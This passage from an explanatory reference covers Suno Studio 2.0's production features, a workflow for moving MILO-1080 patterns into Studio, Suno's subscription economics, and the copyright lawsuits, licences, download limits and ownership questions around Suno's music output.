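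Jack Righteous' *Suno Studio v1.1 Update* covers the first round of improvements. The second round focused more on editing. Suno (2026) explained in February that warp markers let the user stretch parts of a recording to correct its timing, for example by moving a late snare onto the beat. Remove FX makes a version of a clip without reverb or other effects, so a producer can process it differently.

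Version 1.2 also let users work in time signatures such as 7/8, but Suno warned that the setting changed only the grid and the metronome. Studio did not pass the setting to the models that generated new clips, so a model could add a 4/4 drum part to a 7/8 song. At 120 beats per minute, the two would start a bar together only once every 14 seconds. Suno has not mentioned a fix in its later release notes.

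### What Studio 2.0 does

The Verge's *Suno is trying to look more like a real music production tool* describes the earlier Studio as a bare-bones audio editor with AI features, and version 2.0 as much closer to an actual DAW. MIDI made the biggest difference. According to Suno's *MIDI in Studio*, users can record notes from a hardware keyboard, play them on a computer keyboard or draw them into a piano roll, a grid with pitch on the vertical axis and time on the horizontal. Notes in a piano roll can start anywhere and last any length. Users can also snap loosely played notes to the grid, change their velocities and highlight the rows that belong to the song's key.

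Each new MIDI track comes with a wavetable synthesizer, which stores a series of single-cycle waves and moves through them to change the tone. For example, halfway between a sine wave, which has only one harmonic, and a sawtooth, a simple blend would have the sawtooth's upper harmonics at half their amplitude. The Verge calls this synthesizer basic, with two oscillators, much as MusicRadar described the one in MILO-1080. It does have envelopes and a modulation matrix, which lets the user choose which settings the LFOs and envelopes change.

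About two weeks after the launch, Suno fixed a fault called aliasing in the synthesizer's high notes. Audio sampled 48,000 times per second cannot contain frequencies above 24,000 Hz, and any higher frequency the synthesizer generates becomes a false lower one. For example, the seventh harmonic of a 5,000 Hz note should be at 35,000 Hz but would appear at 13,000 Hz, which is out of tune with the rest of the note.

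The chat bar, still in beta, carries out typed requests such as "add a laid-back bass line that follows the drums", an example from Suno's *Studio Chat*. The software checks the project's tracks and may ask whether the bass should follow the kick or play at half speed. It then adds a generated part on a new track and leaves the rest of the project unchanged. The user can undo the addition like any other edit.

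Users can also ask the chat bar to make plugins, small programs that add effects or instruments to a DAW. Suno gives the example of "a filter that opens up on loud drum hits". The finished effect has its own controls, and the user can save it, add it to other projects or ask for changes. Suno did not charge credits for making plugins at launch but said it might later. Suno's product page, *Start from anywhere*, also advertises building synthesizers from scratch, but the company's help pages define a plugin as an audio effect and describe only new presets for the built-in synthesizer.

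Studio cannot load plugins in the standard VST or Audio Units formats. This is a serious limitation for professionals, who may have spent years collecting and learning plugins. A producer who relies on a particular compressor plugin has to finish the mix in another DAW. Suno does not describe any way to move plugins made in Studio to that DAW.

Automation changes a setting over time, following a curve the user draws on the timeline. For example, a curve might raise a filter's cutoff from 250 Hz to 1,000 Hz over eight bars so that a dull bass gradually brightens before the chorus. The user can also control the same setting by hand with a hardware knob.

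Users can export the full song, a selected range or every track separately, as 32-bit audio at 48 kHz. A three-minute stereo track in this format takes about 69 megabytes, and 16 such tracks take 1.1 gigabytes. 48 kHz is also the rate Shulman gave for Suno's models. The 32-bit format helps prevent rounding errors from building up during later mixing, but it cannot add detail that the model never generated.

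### Taking a pattern from MILO-1080 to Studio

The ambient dub pattern from the Idea Generator example has a bass note on step 1 and chords on steps 5 and 13. At 75 beats per minute, with sixteenth-note steps, it lasts 3.2 seconds. To turn the chords into a new organ recording, the user would:

1. Export the pattern from MILO-1080 as MIDI.
2. Upload the file to Studio and set the project to 75 beats per minute.
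3. Play the notes through the wavetable synthesizer and correct any mistakes in the piano roll.
4. Separate the chords from the bass note, select the chord clip and ask the chat bar to play it on a dusty organ.
5. Listen to the two versions that Studio generates and keep one.
6. Export the organ part as a WAV file.

Suno's documentation for Studio lists MIDI as an upload format and describes generating an audio "cover" of a MIDI clip. The export from MILO-1080 is less certain, because Wieduwilt is the only source for it. Any plan restriction on the export is unlikely to be a problem, because anyone with access to Studio already pays for Premier. No one has published an account of the whole route from MILO-1080 to Studio, and it is unclear whether MILO-1080 puts all 16 tracks in one file or whether Studio reads the tempo from it.

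If the MIDI export fails, users can export the chords as a WAV file and drag it onto a MIDI track in Studio, which transcribes the audio into notes. The transcription will probably be better if the chords play alone. Before version 2.0, users extracted MIDI from a stem with a separate command, which cost 10 credits according to Suno's *Exporting from Studio*.

The new organ part may not follow the pattern exactly. Suno acknowledged at launch that some generated parts landed slightly before or after the beat, and advised users to check them against the metronome. In the autumn it reported that generating audio from MIDI had become faster and the results closer to the original notes. *Improvements to Studio* (2026) describes better detection of a clip's first beat, which should reduce the need to line up new parts by hand. Suno has published no measurements for any of this, so it is still worth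 checking new parts against the metronome.

Muting the original MIDI track also makes sense, instead of deleting it. If the second chord is in the wrong place, the user can move it in the MIDI track and generate the organ again.

Suno says using MIDI clips as prompts is unique to Studio. This may be true among commercial DAWs, but the Sony drum model described earlier also generates audio from MIDI. The feature is useful to MILO-1080 users because it keeps the melody and rhythm while replacing the sound. With a text prompt alone, the model would also generate the notes.

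### How the two tools compare

Wieduwilt describes MILO-1080 as a tool for sketching loops and Studio as a complementary tool for arranging full songs. Studio has changed a great deal since he wrote that in March, but the distinction still holds. A dash means the published descriptions do not mention the function.

| | MILO-1080 | Suno Studio 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Beats and loops | Recording, arranging and mixing songs |
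| Plan | Pro, according to Wieduwilt | Premier |
| Monthly price of that plan in late November 2026 | $10 | $30 |
| Entering notes | Step grid | Piano roll, recording or chat |
| Probability and Euclidean rhythms | Yes | — |
| Arranging a song | Ten patches and a Song window | Timeline |
| Recording voices and instruments | — | Yes |
| Automation | — | Yes |
| Reverb | — | Yes |
| Exporting all tracks separately | — | Yes |

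Studio gives more control over a finished song, while MILO-1080 is quicker for building and varying a repeating beat. A user who wants a hi-hat to play 60% of the time in Studio would have to delete notes by hand or ask the chat bar for variations. Studio also costs three times as much, so someone who only wants drum loops has little reason to pay for it.

There is no evidence that Studio has absorbed MILO-1080's step sequencer. Suno's *Studio 2.0* lists 12 help articles, and none is about a sequencer. The closest function in Studio is an arpeggiator, which creates rhythmic patterns from held chords but does not let the user switch individual steps on and off. Both tools also have a synthesizer, effects and a way to generate notes from a description, but WavTool could generate MIDI long before MILO-1080 came out, and synthesizers and effects are standard in DAWs.

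Suno may still add a step sequencer to Studio. In *Introducing Studio 2.0*, Phipps (2026) listed step sequencers among the familiar tools that "ought to be available" in new music software, including Studio. He did not mention that Suno had released one five months earlier.

Suno's release notes omit MILO-1080 but include beta features, an iMessage keyboard and a generator for soccer anthems, so the sequencer's experimental status does not fully explain its absence. The omission suggests that MILO-1080 was a side project with little role in the company's plans for Studio, though Suno may simply keep Labs projects out of the notes.

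### Why Suno wants producers to subscribe

RouteNote reported in March that Suno had 2 million paid subscribers, a figure from Suno's own announcement. MusicRadar gives the same number as "active users", but that term would also cover people with free accounts, so the total number of users is presumably much larger.

Two million subscribers paying the lowest regular price, $8 a month for Pro with annual billing, would bring in $192 million a year before discounts, refunds and app-store fees. If a tenth of them had Premier instead, at its annual rate of $24 a month, revenue would rise by 20%, to about $230 million. Suno therefore doesn't need most of its users to become producers for Studio to pay off.

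Suno's value has grown faster than its revenue. According to *$147M/year GarageBand for AI music production* (2025), by the private-company research firm Sacra, Suno was worth $500 million at the end of 2024, about 11 times its annual revenue of $45 million. On 3 June 2026, Shulman (2026), in *Suno raises $400M+ Series D at a $5.4B Valuation*, announced a valuation of $5.4 billion, about 28 times the $192 million revenue estimate. The second ratio is rough because Suno had probably gained subscribers since March, but investors clearly expect much more growth.

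Studio could help by keeping subscribers longer. Someone who makes a birthday song may cancel the next month, while a producer with a dozen unfinished projects in Studio has a reason to keep paying. Producers also have a reason to stay because plugins made in the chat bar work only in Studio, and Studio exports are exempt from Suno's new monthly download limits.

Studio may also be cheap for Suno to run for much of the time people use it. Its hardware requirements include a fairly modern processor and 4 gigabytes of memory, which suggests that the synthesizer and effects run on the user's computer. If so, an hour spent adjusting a mix costs Suno far less than an hour spent generating songs.

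Phipps gives a more musical explanation. He writes that text prompts are good for inspiration but "no substitute" for playing a part on a keyboard or recording an instrument. He argues that musicians also need to turn a knob and hear the change immediately. This is a significant concession from a company that became successful by selling prompts, and it partly answers the MusicRadar editor's question about where the fun is. The two explanations are compatible, because musicians are likely to keep paying for a program they enjoy using.

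Suno's plans extend beyond tools for producers. Contrary Research's *Suno* describes the company as trying to combine music creation, streaming and short videos on one platform. Since launching Studio 2.0, Suno has released albums, a speech generator and a daily songwriting challenge. It is adding professional tools to a mass-market product, and most of its 2 million subscribers are probably not professional producers.

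### The claim about Grammy winners

Suno says "Grammy-winning artists" have used Studio to "make chart-topping hits", according to Music Business Worldwide, but neither that report nor Phipps's announcement names an artist or a song. Before Studio existed, Suno made a similar claim in *A New Level of Creative Control*, which counts "Diamond-certified and Grammy-winning musicians" among thousands of artists who use Suno every day. That passage doesn't name any of them either.

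The claim is plausible, because many people have won Grammys, including little-known producers and engineers, and "used" could mean anything from generating a chorus to separating one vocal. Artists may prefer not to be named, given Suno's poor reputation among musicians. But without names, no one can check whether Studio contributed anything important to a hit, so the claim is weak evidence of the program's quality.

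Public praise from artists would not necessarily settle the matter, because Suno's Spark programme for artists reportedly requires participants to promote the company and not to criticise it. Participants may like Studio, but they could not freely say if they didn't. There is no evidence that the unnamed Grammy winners belong to Spark. A named song would be more convincing, especially if a producer with no such agreement explained which parts came from Studio.

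## Training lawsuits, licences and the right to use exported music

Record labels, music publishers and collecting societies in four countries are suing Suno, mostly over the music it used to train its models. A collecting society licenses songs and collects royalties for their writers. The labels have not sued Suno's users, but the disputes, and the licences Suno has signed to settle or avoid them, affect which models people can use and what they may do with the music they make.

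Most recorded music has two copyrights. One covers the composition, meaning the melody, harmony and lyrics, and usually belongs to songwriters and their publishers. The other covers the sound recording and usually belongs to a label. A company that trains a model on a recorded song can therefore face claims from both sets of owners.

### Universal and Sony

Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno in federal court in Boston in June 2024, accusing it of copying 560 listed recordings without permission to train its models. Warner settled in November 2025, but Universal and Sony did not. Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026) described the unsettled cases in June as Sony's, perhaps because Universal had settled with Udio, a rival music generator, in October 2025. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch* (2026) still named Universal as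 a plaintiff against Suno on 9 September, and Universal and Sony filed a second suit nine days later.

The labels say they named only 560 recordings at first because Suno would not disclose what it had trained on, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026), an entry in a news service that tracks AI copyright cases. After getting access to the training data, they tried to add 61,026 works to the original case. Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV refused and suggested a separate suit, which they filed over 60,202 recordings.

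Terms.Law's *Suno AI Music Rights*, a legal guide for Suno users, reports that the labels want up to $150,000 per work. At that maximum, damages would be $84 million for 560 recordings and about $9 billion for the 60,202 in the second suit, well above Suno's $5.4 billion valuation. But US law reserves the maximum for wilful infringement, and the normal minimum is $750 per work, or about $45 million for the second suit.

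The labels also allege that Suno obtained the music by using stream-ripping software to get around YouTube's "rolling cipher", a changing code that makes audio files harder to download. Section 1201(a) of US copyright law prohibits bypassing technology that controls access to copyrighted works. This claim could succeed even if the court finds the training lawful.

Suno admits much of the labels' factual account. In its October answer to the second suit, it says it built its models by showing a program millions of recordings to derive "statistical insights". According to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026), it also admits taking audio from YouTube with a tool called YT-DLP but denies breaking the law.

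Suno's first defence is fair use, a US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Suno argues that any copying happened in a back-end process the public never saw and that the purpose of the copying was to make a new product. It also accuses the labels of misusing their copyrights to extend a monopoly over music, and argues that they lack standing to bring the YouTube claim.

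The effect on the market may be the hardest issue for Suno. Under the labels' "market dilution" theory, large numbers of generated songs can harm the market for human music even if none of them copies a particular recording. The labels' second complaint cites a report by the streaming service Deezer that AI tracks made up more than half of its daily uploads in July 2026. That figure doesn't measure how often people play those tracks, and unplayed tracks take little income from anyone.

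A fair use ruling is unlikely before the second half of 2027. The motions that could decide the first case are due on 22 June 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). On 30 October, Suno asked Judge Saylor to pause the labels' second suit until he rules on fair use in the first. He had said in August that he could pause a parallel case for this reason.

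### The other cases

| Who sued | Where | When | Subject | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal and Sony, first suit | Boston | June 2024 | 560 recordings, YouTube downloads | Main motions due 22 June 2027 |
| Universal and Sony, second suit | Boston | 18 September 2026 | 60,202 recordings, YouTube downloads | Suno requested a pause on 30 October |
| GEMA | Munich | January 2025 | Six compositions | GEMA won on 31 July 2026, but the judgment was not yet final |
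| Koda | Copenhagen | November 2025 | Danish songwriters' music | Lawsuit filed |
| SOCAN | Federal Court of Canada | 2 September 2026 | Canadian songwriters' music | Claim filed |
| Round Hill Music | Northern California | 17 August 2026 | Compositions | Suno is the only remaining defendant |
| Reservoir | Northern California | 21 October 2026 | 1,050 compositions | Lawsuit filed |
| Jason Isbell and three other artists | Massachusetts | 1 September 2026 | Names and likenesses | Suno denies the claims |

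Independent musicians have filed proposed class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of a much larger group, over training. The country musician Tony Justice filed one in Massachusetts in June 2025, and another group filed one in Illinois that October. It is unclear what stage the two cases have reached. They matter because many independent musicians own their recordings and would receive nothing from a settlement with a major label.

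Isbell's proposed class action is about identity rather than training. Its central accusation, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*, is that Suno extracts and exploits the attributes that identify a musician. Suno told Axios the claims are without merit. The company blocks prompts that directly ask for a song in the likeness of a known artist.

Round Hill says its damages could reach or exceed $1 billion and that it does not intend to settle. It originally also sued Bright Data, a web-scraping company, but dropped that part of the case in October, as did Gerencia 360 Music in a related suit, according to PayAuthors' *Round Hill Music and Gerencia 360 Music drop web-scraping company Bright Data* (2026). Another publisher, Reservoir, cites an admission from one of Suno's own court answers in its complaint, according to PayAuthors' *Reservoir also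 sues Suno over 1,050 compositions* (2026). In November, companies that own rights to songs by Elvis Presley and Eminem filed the latest suits, according to Chen's *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement* (2026).

### What the Munich court decided

GEMA, the German collecting society, has won the only major ruling against Suno so far. The case concerned six songs: "Atemlos", "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin", "Big in Japan", "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". GEMA argued that Suno had stored and used them in a way that made the results barely distinguishable from the originals, according to n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026). Suno denied copying them directly but admitted using some music, including "Forever Young", during development.

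The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), from a British journalists' union branch that is openly hostile to AI companies, gives a useful account of the reasoning. The court found infringement at four points:

1. Suno copied the songs for training in the United States.
2. The model itself contained copies, because it had memorised the songs.
3. Suno made those copies available to the public by offering the model.
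4. The generated music reproduced the songs and communicated them to the public.

On the first point, the German judges had to apply American law, and they wrote about 30 pages on fair use. They concluded that Suno had no lawful access to the songs because it had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions. Their conclusion does not bind Judge Saylor, who will decide on different evidence.

The second point could matter more to AI companies generally. The court compared the model to an MP3 or JPEG file, which discards some detail but still contains a copy of the work. A British court had reached the opposite conclusion about an image model in a case brought by Getty. The comparison is convincing for a song the model can reproduce on request, but less so for the rest of its training data. An MP3 encoder preserves every song it encodes, while a model may reproduce only a few of the millions it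 learned from.

The court barred Suno from copying the works or training on them without permission and ordered it to disclose information about its profits. The court had not yet decided damages, and the judgment was not final on the day of the ruling, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report by the German music site laut.de. The Danish case raises similar issues. Music Business Worldwide's September roundup mentions no step in that case after Koda's filing.

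### The licences and v6

Suno's settlement with Warner in November 2025 also gave it its first major licence. Suno agreed to launch licensed models and retire its existing ones, according to *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026). Suno signed a deal with the music company BMG in August 2026. The distributor Believe, which owns TuneCore, followed on 8 September, five months after it had blocked the distribution of music made with Suno. Songs made on Suno can now become eligible for distribution through both of Believe's services.

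The financial terms are secret, though Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, told Axios that the agreements include revenue sharing. Constantin reports that the labels get paid straight away, while artists will get paid through products that do not exist yet. Artists would opt in to these products, for example by letting fans remix their songs. Performers may still be dissatisfied with their share under a label licence. Tech Times reported that the American Federation of Musicians has sued both Warner and Universal over money from AI settlements.

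Suno launched v6 on 9 September and retired its earlier models. Brody says the company trained v6 from scratch, without data from Universal or Sony. He told Music Business Worldwide in broad terms that the training data consisted of licensed material from Suno's partners, user data and lessons from earlier research. Axios reports that Suno trained v6 on licensed Warner music and user data, and was only then adding music from BMG and from participating Believe and TuneCore artists. Suno has not published which catalogues it used or how much music they contained.

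"User data" here means the preference data Suno already collected to adjust its models, according to the company, and not audio that users uploaded.

Campbell (2026) reports in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* that Universal and Sony accuse Suno of finding a roundabout way to train v6 on their unlicensed recordings. The preference data is one possible route, because users formed many of those preferences by listening to songs from the older models. If that is the argument, the court would have to decide whether learning from people's reactions to a model's output counts as using the recordings that model was trained on. This seems a harder case for the labels than the original one, since a preference for one chorus over another contains no audio.

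Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ* promises that existing songs will stay in users' libraries and remain playable after Suno retires the old models. Users can still extend or remix these songs, but the results may sound different because the new models will generate them. Retiring the old models does not resolve the claims over past training.

### Download limits and MILO-1080

Pro and Premier subscribers could download as many songs as they liked before September, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*. Download limits began on 3 September. The table shows the estimated number of songs each plan's credits could generate at five credits per song.

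| Plan | Credits | Songs those credits could make | Downloads included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 50 a day | 10 a day | 7 in total |
| Pro | 2,500 a month | 500 a month | 20 a month |
| Premier | 10,000 a month | 2,000 a month | 60 a month |
| Platinum | 15,000 a month | 3,000 a month | 120 a month |

A Pro subscriber can therefore download only about 4% of the songs they could make with their credits. A song counts as one download, even if the user later downloads its stems or another format. The limits also cover songs made before September. Unused downloads expire at the end of the month, but subscribers can buy more. Work downloaded from Suno Studio is exempt.

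Suno says in *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) that the limits will make it harder for "bad actors" to export music in bulk. The limits probably also suit Suno's partners, because a song that stays on Suno does not compete with their songs on Spotify.

Suno has not said whether exports from MILO-1080 count toward the limits, and neither the FAQ nor the announcement mentions the instrument. Read literally, the rules neither count its exports nor exempt them. The limits apply to songs, and a beat built in the sequencer may never have appeared in the user's library as a song. The exemption applies to Studio, which does not include MILO-1080.

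Suno would have a reason to count WAV exports as downloads. If CLIP accepts a long enough region, someone could load a whole song onto a track, play it once and export it without using up a download. There would be little point in limiting MIDI exports, since they contain no audio.

According to Terms.Law, users can sell Suno's output only if they downloaded it through an approved channel and within their allowance. Recording the playback with other software does not qualify. If MILO-1080's export function is not an approved channel, a producer could have a WAV file but no right to sell it. Suno seems unlikely to object to customers using its own export button, but a producer planning a commercial release should still ask Suno for a written answer first.

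### What ownership means in Suno's terms

Suno's current terms assign Pro and Premier subscribers "all of its right, title and interest" in output that Suno owns, according to ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms. Terms.Law points out that this clause does not name the newer Platinum plan, although Suno advertises commercial rights for it. Free users may use their music only for personal, non-commercial purposes.

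Suno can grant users only the rights it has. Under its terms, Suno does not promise that any copyright exists in the output, and it has told users that it cannot guarantee their local copyright office will protect it. Until late 2025, Suno's website said that paying subscribers "own the songs", according to Neon Music, but the wording changed around the time of the Warner settlement.

PCAM's *They Didn’t Own the Music Used to Create the Platform*, an article from a British composers' organisation, goes a little too far in calling the assignment "legally meaningless in practice". The assignment cannot stop a stranger from copying an unprotected song, but it makes it difficult for Suno to claim the song from the subscriber later. The subscriber also keeps the right to sell a permitted download after cancelling.

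The US Copyright Office's main report on AI-assisted work, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2: Copyrightability* (January 2025), concluded that copyright requires a human author and that prompts alone do not currently give users enough control to qualify as authors. Copyright can still cover a person's own work that remains perceptible in the output, as well as their creative changes to generated material or creative arrangement of it. The Office decides case by case whether a human contribution qualifies.

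Hypebot's *Why AI Song Generators Don't Grant Copyright* (2026) attributes an "authorship gap" to the design of song generators. That is fairly good news for people who use a step sequencer, because someone who places and edits individual notes can point to much more as their own than someone who types a sentence. The result still has to be creative, however much work went into it.

### One beat with four sources

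A single track can combine four parts with quite different legal positions. For example, a Pro subscriber might program a drum pattern by hand, use GEN to make a snare from the prompt "slammed car door", add a two-second clip from a song they generated in 2025, and write a bassline for the built-in synthesizer.

| Element | Suno's current terms | US copyright | Risk from the training disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
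| Hand-programmed pattern | The user keeps any rights in it | Protected only if it is original enough | None |
| Generated snare | Commercial use allowed if the export is a permitted download | Probably none | Low |
| Clip from the older song | The same, with possible limits from how the user made the song | Only for human work that is still audible | Highest of the four |
| Synthesizer bass | The user keeps any rights in the notes | Notes protected if original, and probably the recording too | Very low |

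The user owns the pattern, but copyright may protect little of it. No one can claim the simple pop beat from the start of this reference, because so many songs already use it. Short basslines can have the same problem. In *Gray v. Hudson* (2022), a rapper sued Katy Perry over a repeating eight-note figure, and a federal appeals court held that the figure was too ordinary to protect. A longer or more unusual bassline would have a better chance of protection. The user also gives Suno a broad licence to use whatever they submit to the service.

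A user may be free to sell a track containing a snare generated by MILO-1080, but another producer who copies the snare from that track probably doesn't infringe any rights. This is a small loss, because producers rarely depend on being the only person with a particular snare.

The clip needs the most checking because Suno's rules on commercial rights seem to differ. On its *Royalty Free Music* page, those rights depended on the user having a paid plan when they created the song. The newer FAQ grants them for any song that someone downloads "as a paying subscriber", which could include songs made on a free account. Terms.Law advises users not to assume that upgrading clears older songs for commercial use. Following the stricter rule is safer, at least until Suno explains how the two relate.

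Whether the older song was a remix also matters, because Suno's terms prohibit commercial use of anything made with its remix features, even on a paid plan. Under a clause quoted by ConductAtlas, the original creator and the remixer own a remix jointly and equally, to the extent that any copyright exists. Suno has not said whether CLIP counts as a remix feature. It probably doesn't when users sample their own songs, but a clip from a remix of someone else's song should not be used in a commercial release.

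The user can reduce the uncertainty by downloading the older song through the normal menu before using it. This uses one of the month's 20 downloads and creates a record that the source was a permitted download. If the user wrote the song's lyrics or melody, copyright can still protect those parts, though a two-second clip may contain very little of either.

If the user has chosen and arranged the sounds in a beat creatively, copyright can cover that arrangement, though other people could still reuse a generated sound from it, such as a snare. Someone who registers the beat in the US has to disclose any significant AI-generated material and exclude it from the claim. Saving the MIDI file and dated snapshots of the project would help show which choices the user made.

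Terms.Law found no promise in Suno's terms to cover subscribers' legal costs if a rights holder complains. The terms also limit Suno's liability to $100 or what the subscriber paid in the previous six months, whichever is greater. The limit is therefore $100 for a Pro subscriber paying $10 a month and $180 for a Premier subscriber paying $30.

### Does a one-second drum sound raise the same issues?

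The length of the output makes little difference to the training claims, because any copying of full recordings to train the model happened long before a user requested a sound. Rights holders can reasonably argue that a generated snare sounds good partly because the model learned from thousands of professionally recorded drums, and that Suno should have paid for them. Suno replies that the model learned general statistical patterns and made a new product. A drum hit suits that argument especially well, because nobody owns the idea of a short burst of noise with a sharp attack.

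The two positions differ more on market harm. The labels' dilution theory is weaker for drum sounds than for songs, because a generated pop song can compete with a human one for listeners and a single snare sound can't. The theory would be stronger for companies that sell sample packs, whose customers might use GEN instead.

Claims about the output depend heavily on its length. One snare hit contains no melody or lyrics, so it is very unlikely to infringe a composition. US law also allows people to imitate a recording, even closely, if they make the sounds independently, so a generated snare that merely resembles a famous one should be safe. But if the model had memorised the original and reproduced its audio, the labels could argue that this was copying, not imitation, much as the Munich court reasoned about complete songs.

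Even then, American courts disagree about very short samples. In *Bridgeport Music v. Dimension Films* (2005), which concerned a group's use of two seconds of guitar, an appeals court held that sampling a recording requires permission, however short the sample. Another appeals court rejected that rule in *VMG Salsoul v. Ciccone* (2016), which concerned a 0.23-second horn hit in Madonna's "Vogue". It held that the copying was too trivial to infringe because an ordinary listener would not recognise the source. Neither decision binds the federal court in Boston.

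A two-second clip of an older Suno song gives rights holders more basis for a claim, because it can contain part of a melody, a voice and several instruments, all produced by a model whose training is in dispute. YouTube's automated copyright system could also flag a recognisable passage, and the user would have to respond at their own expense. Most clips probably won't resemble any particular song, but it is worth checking a clip for a familiar tune before building a track around it.
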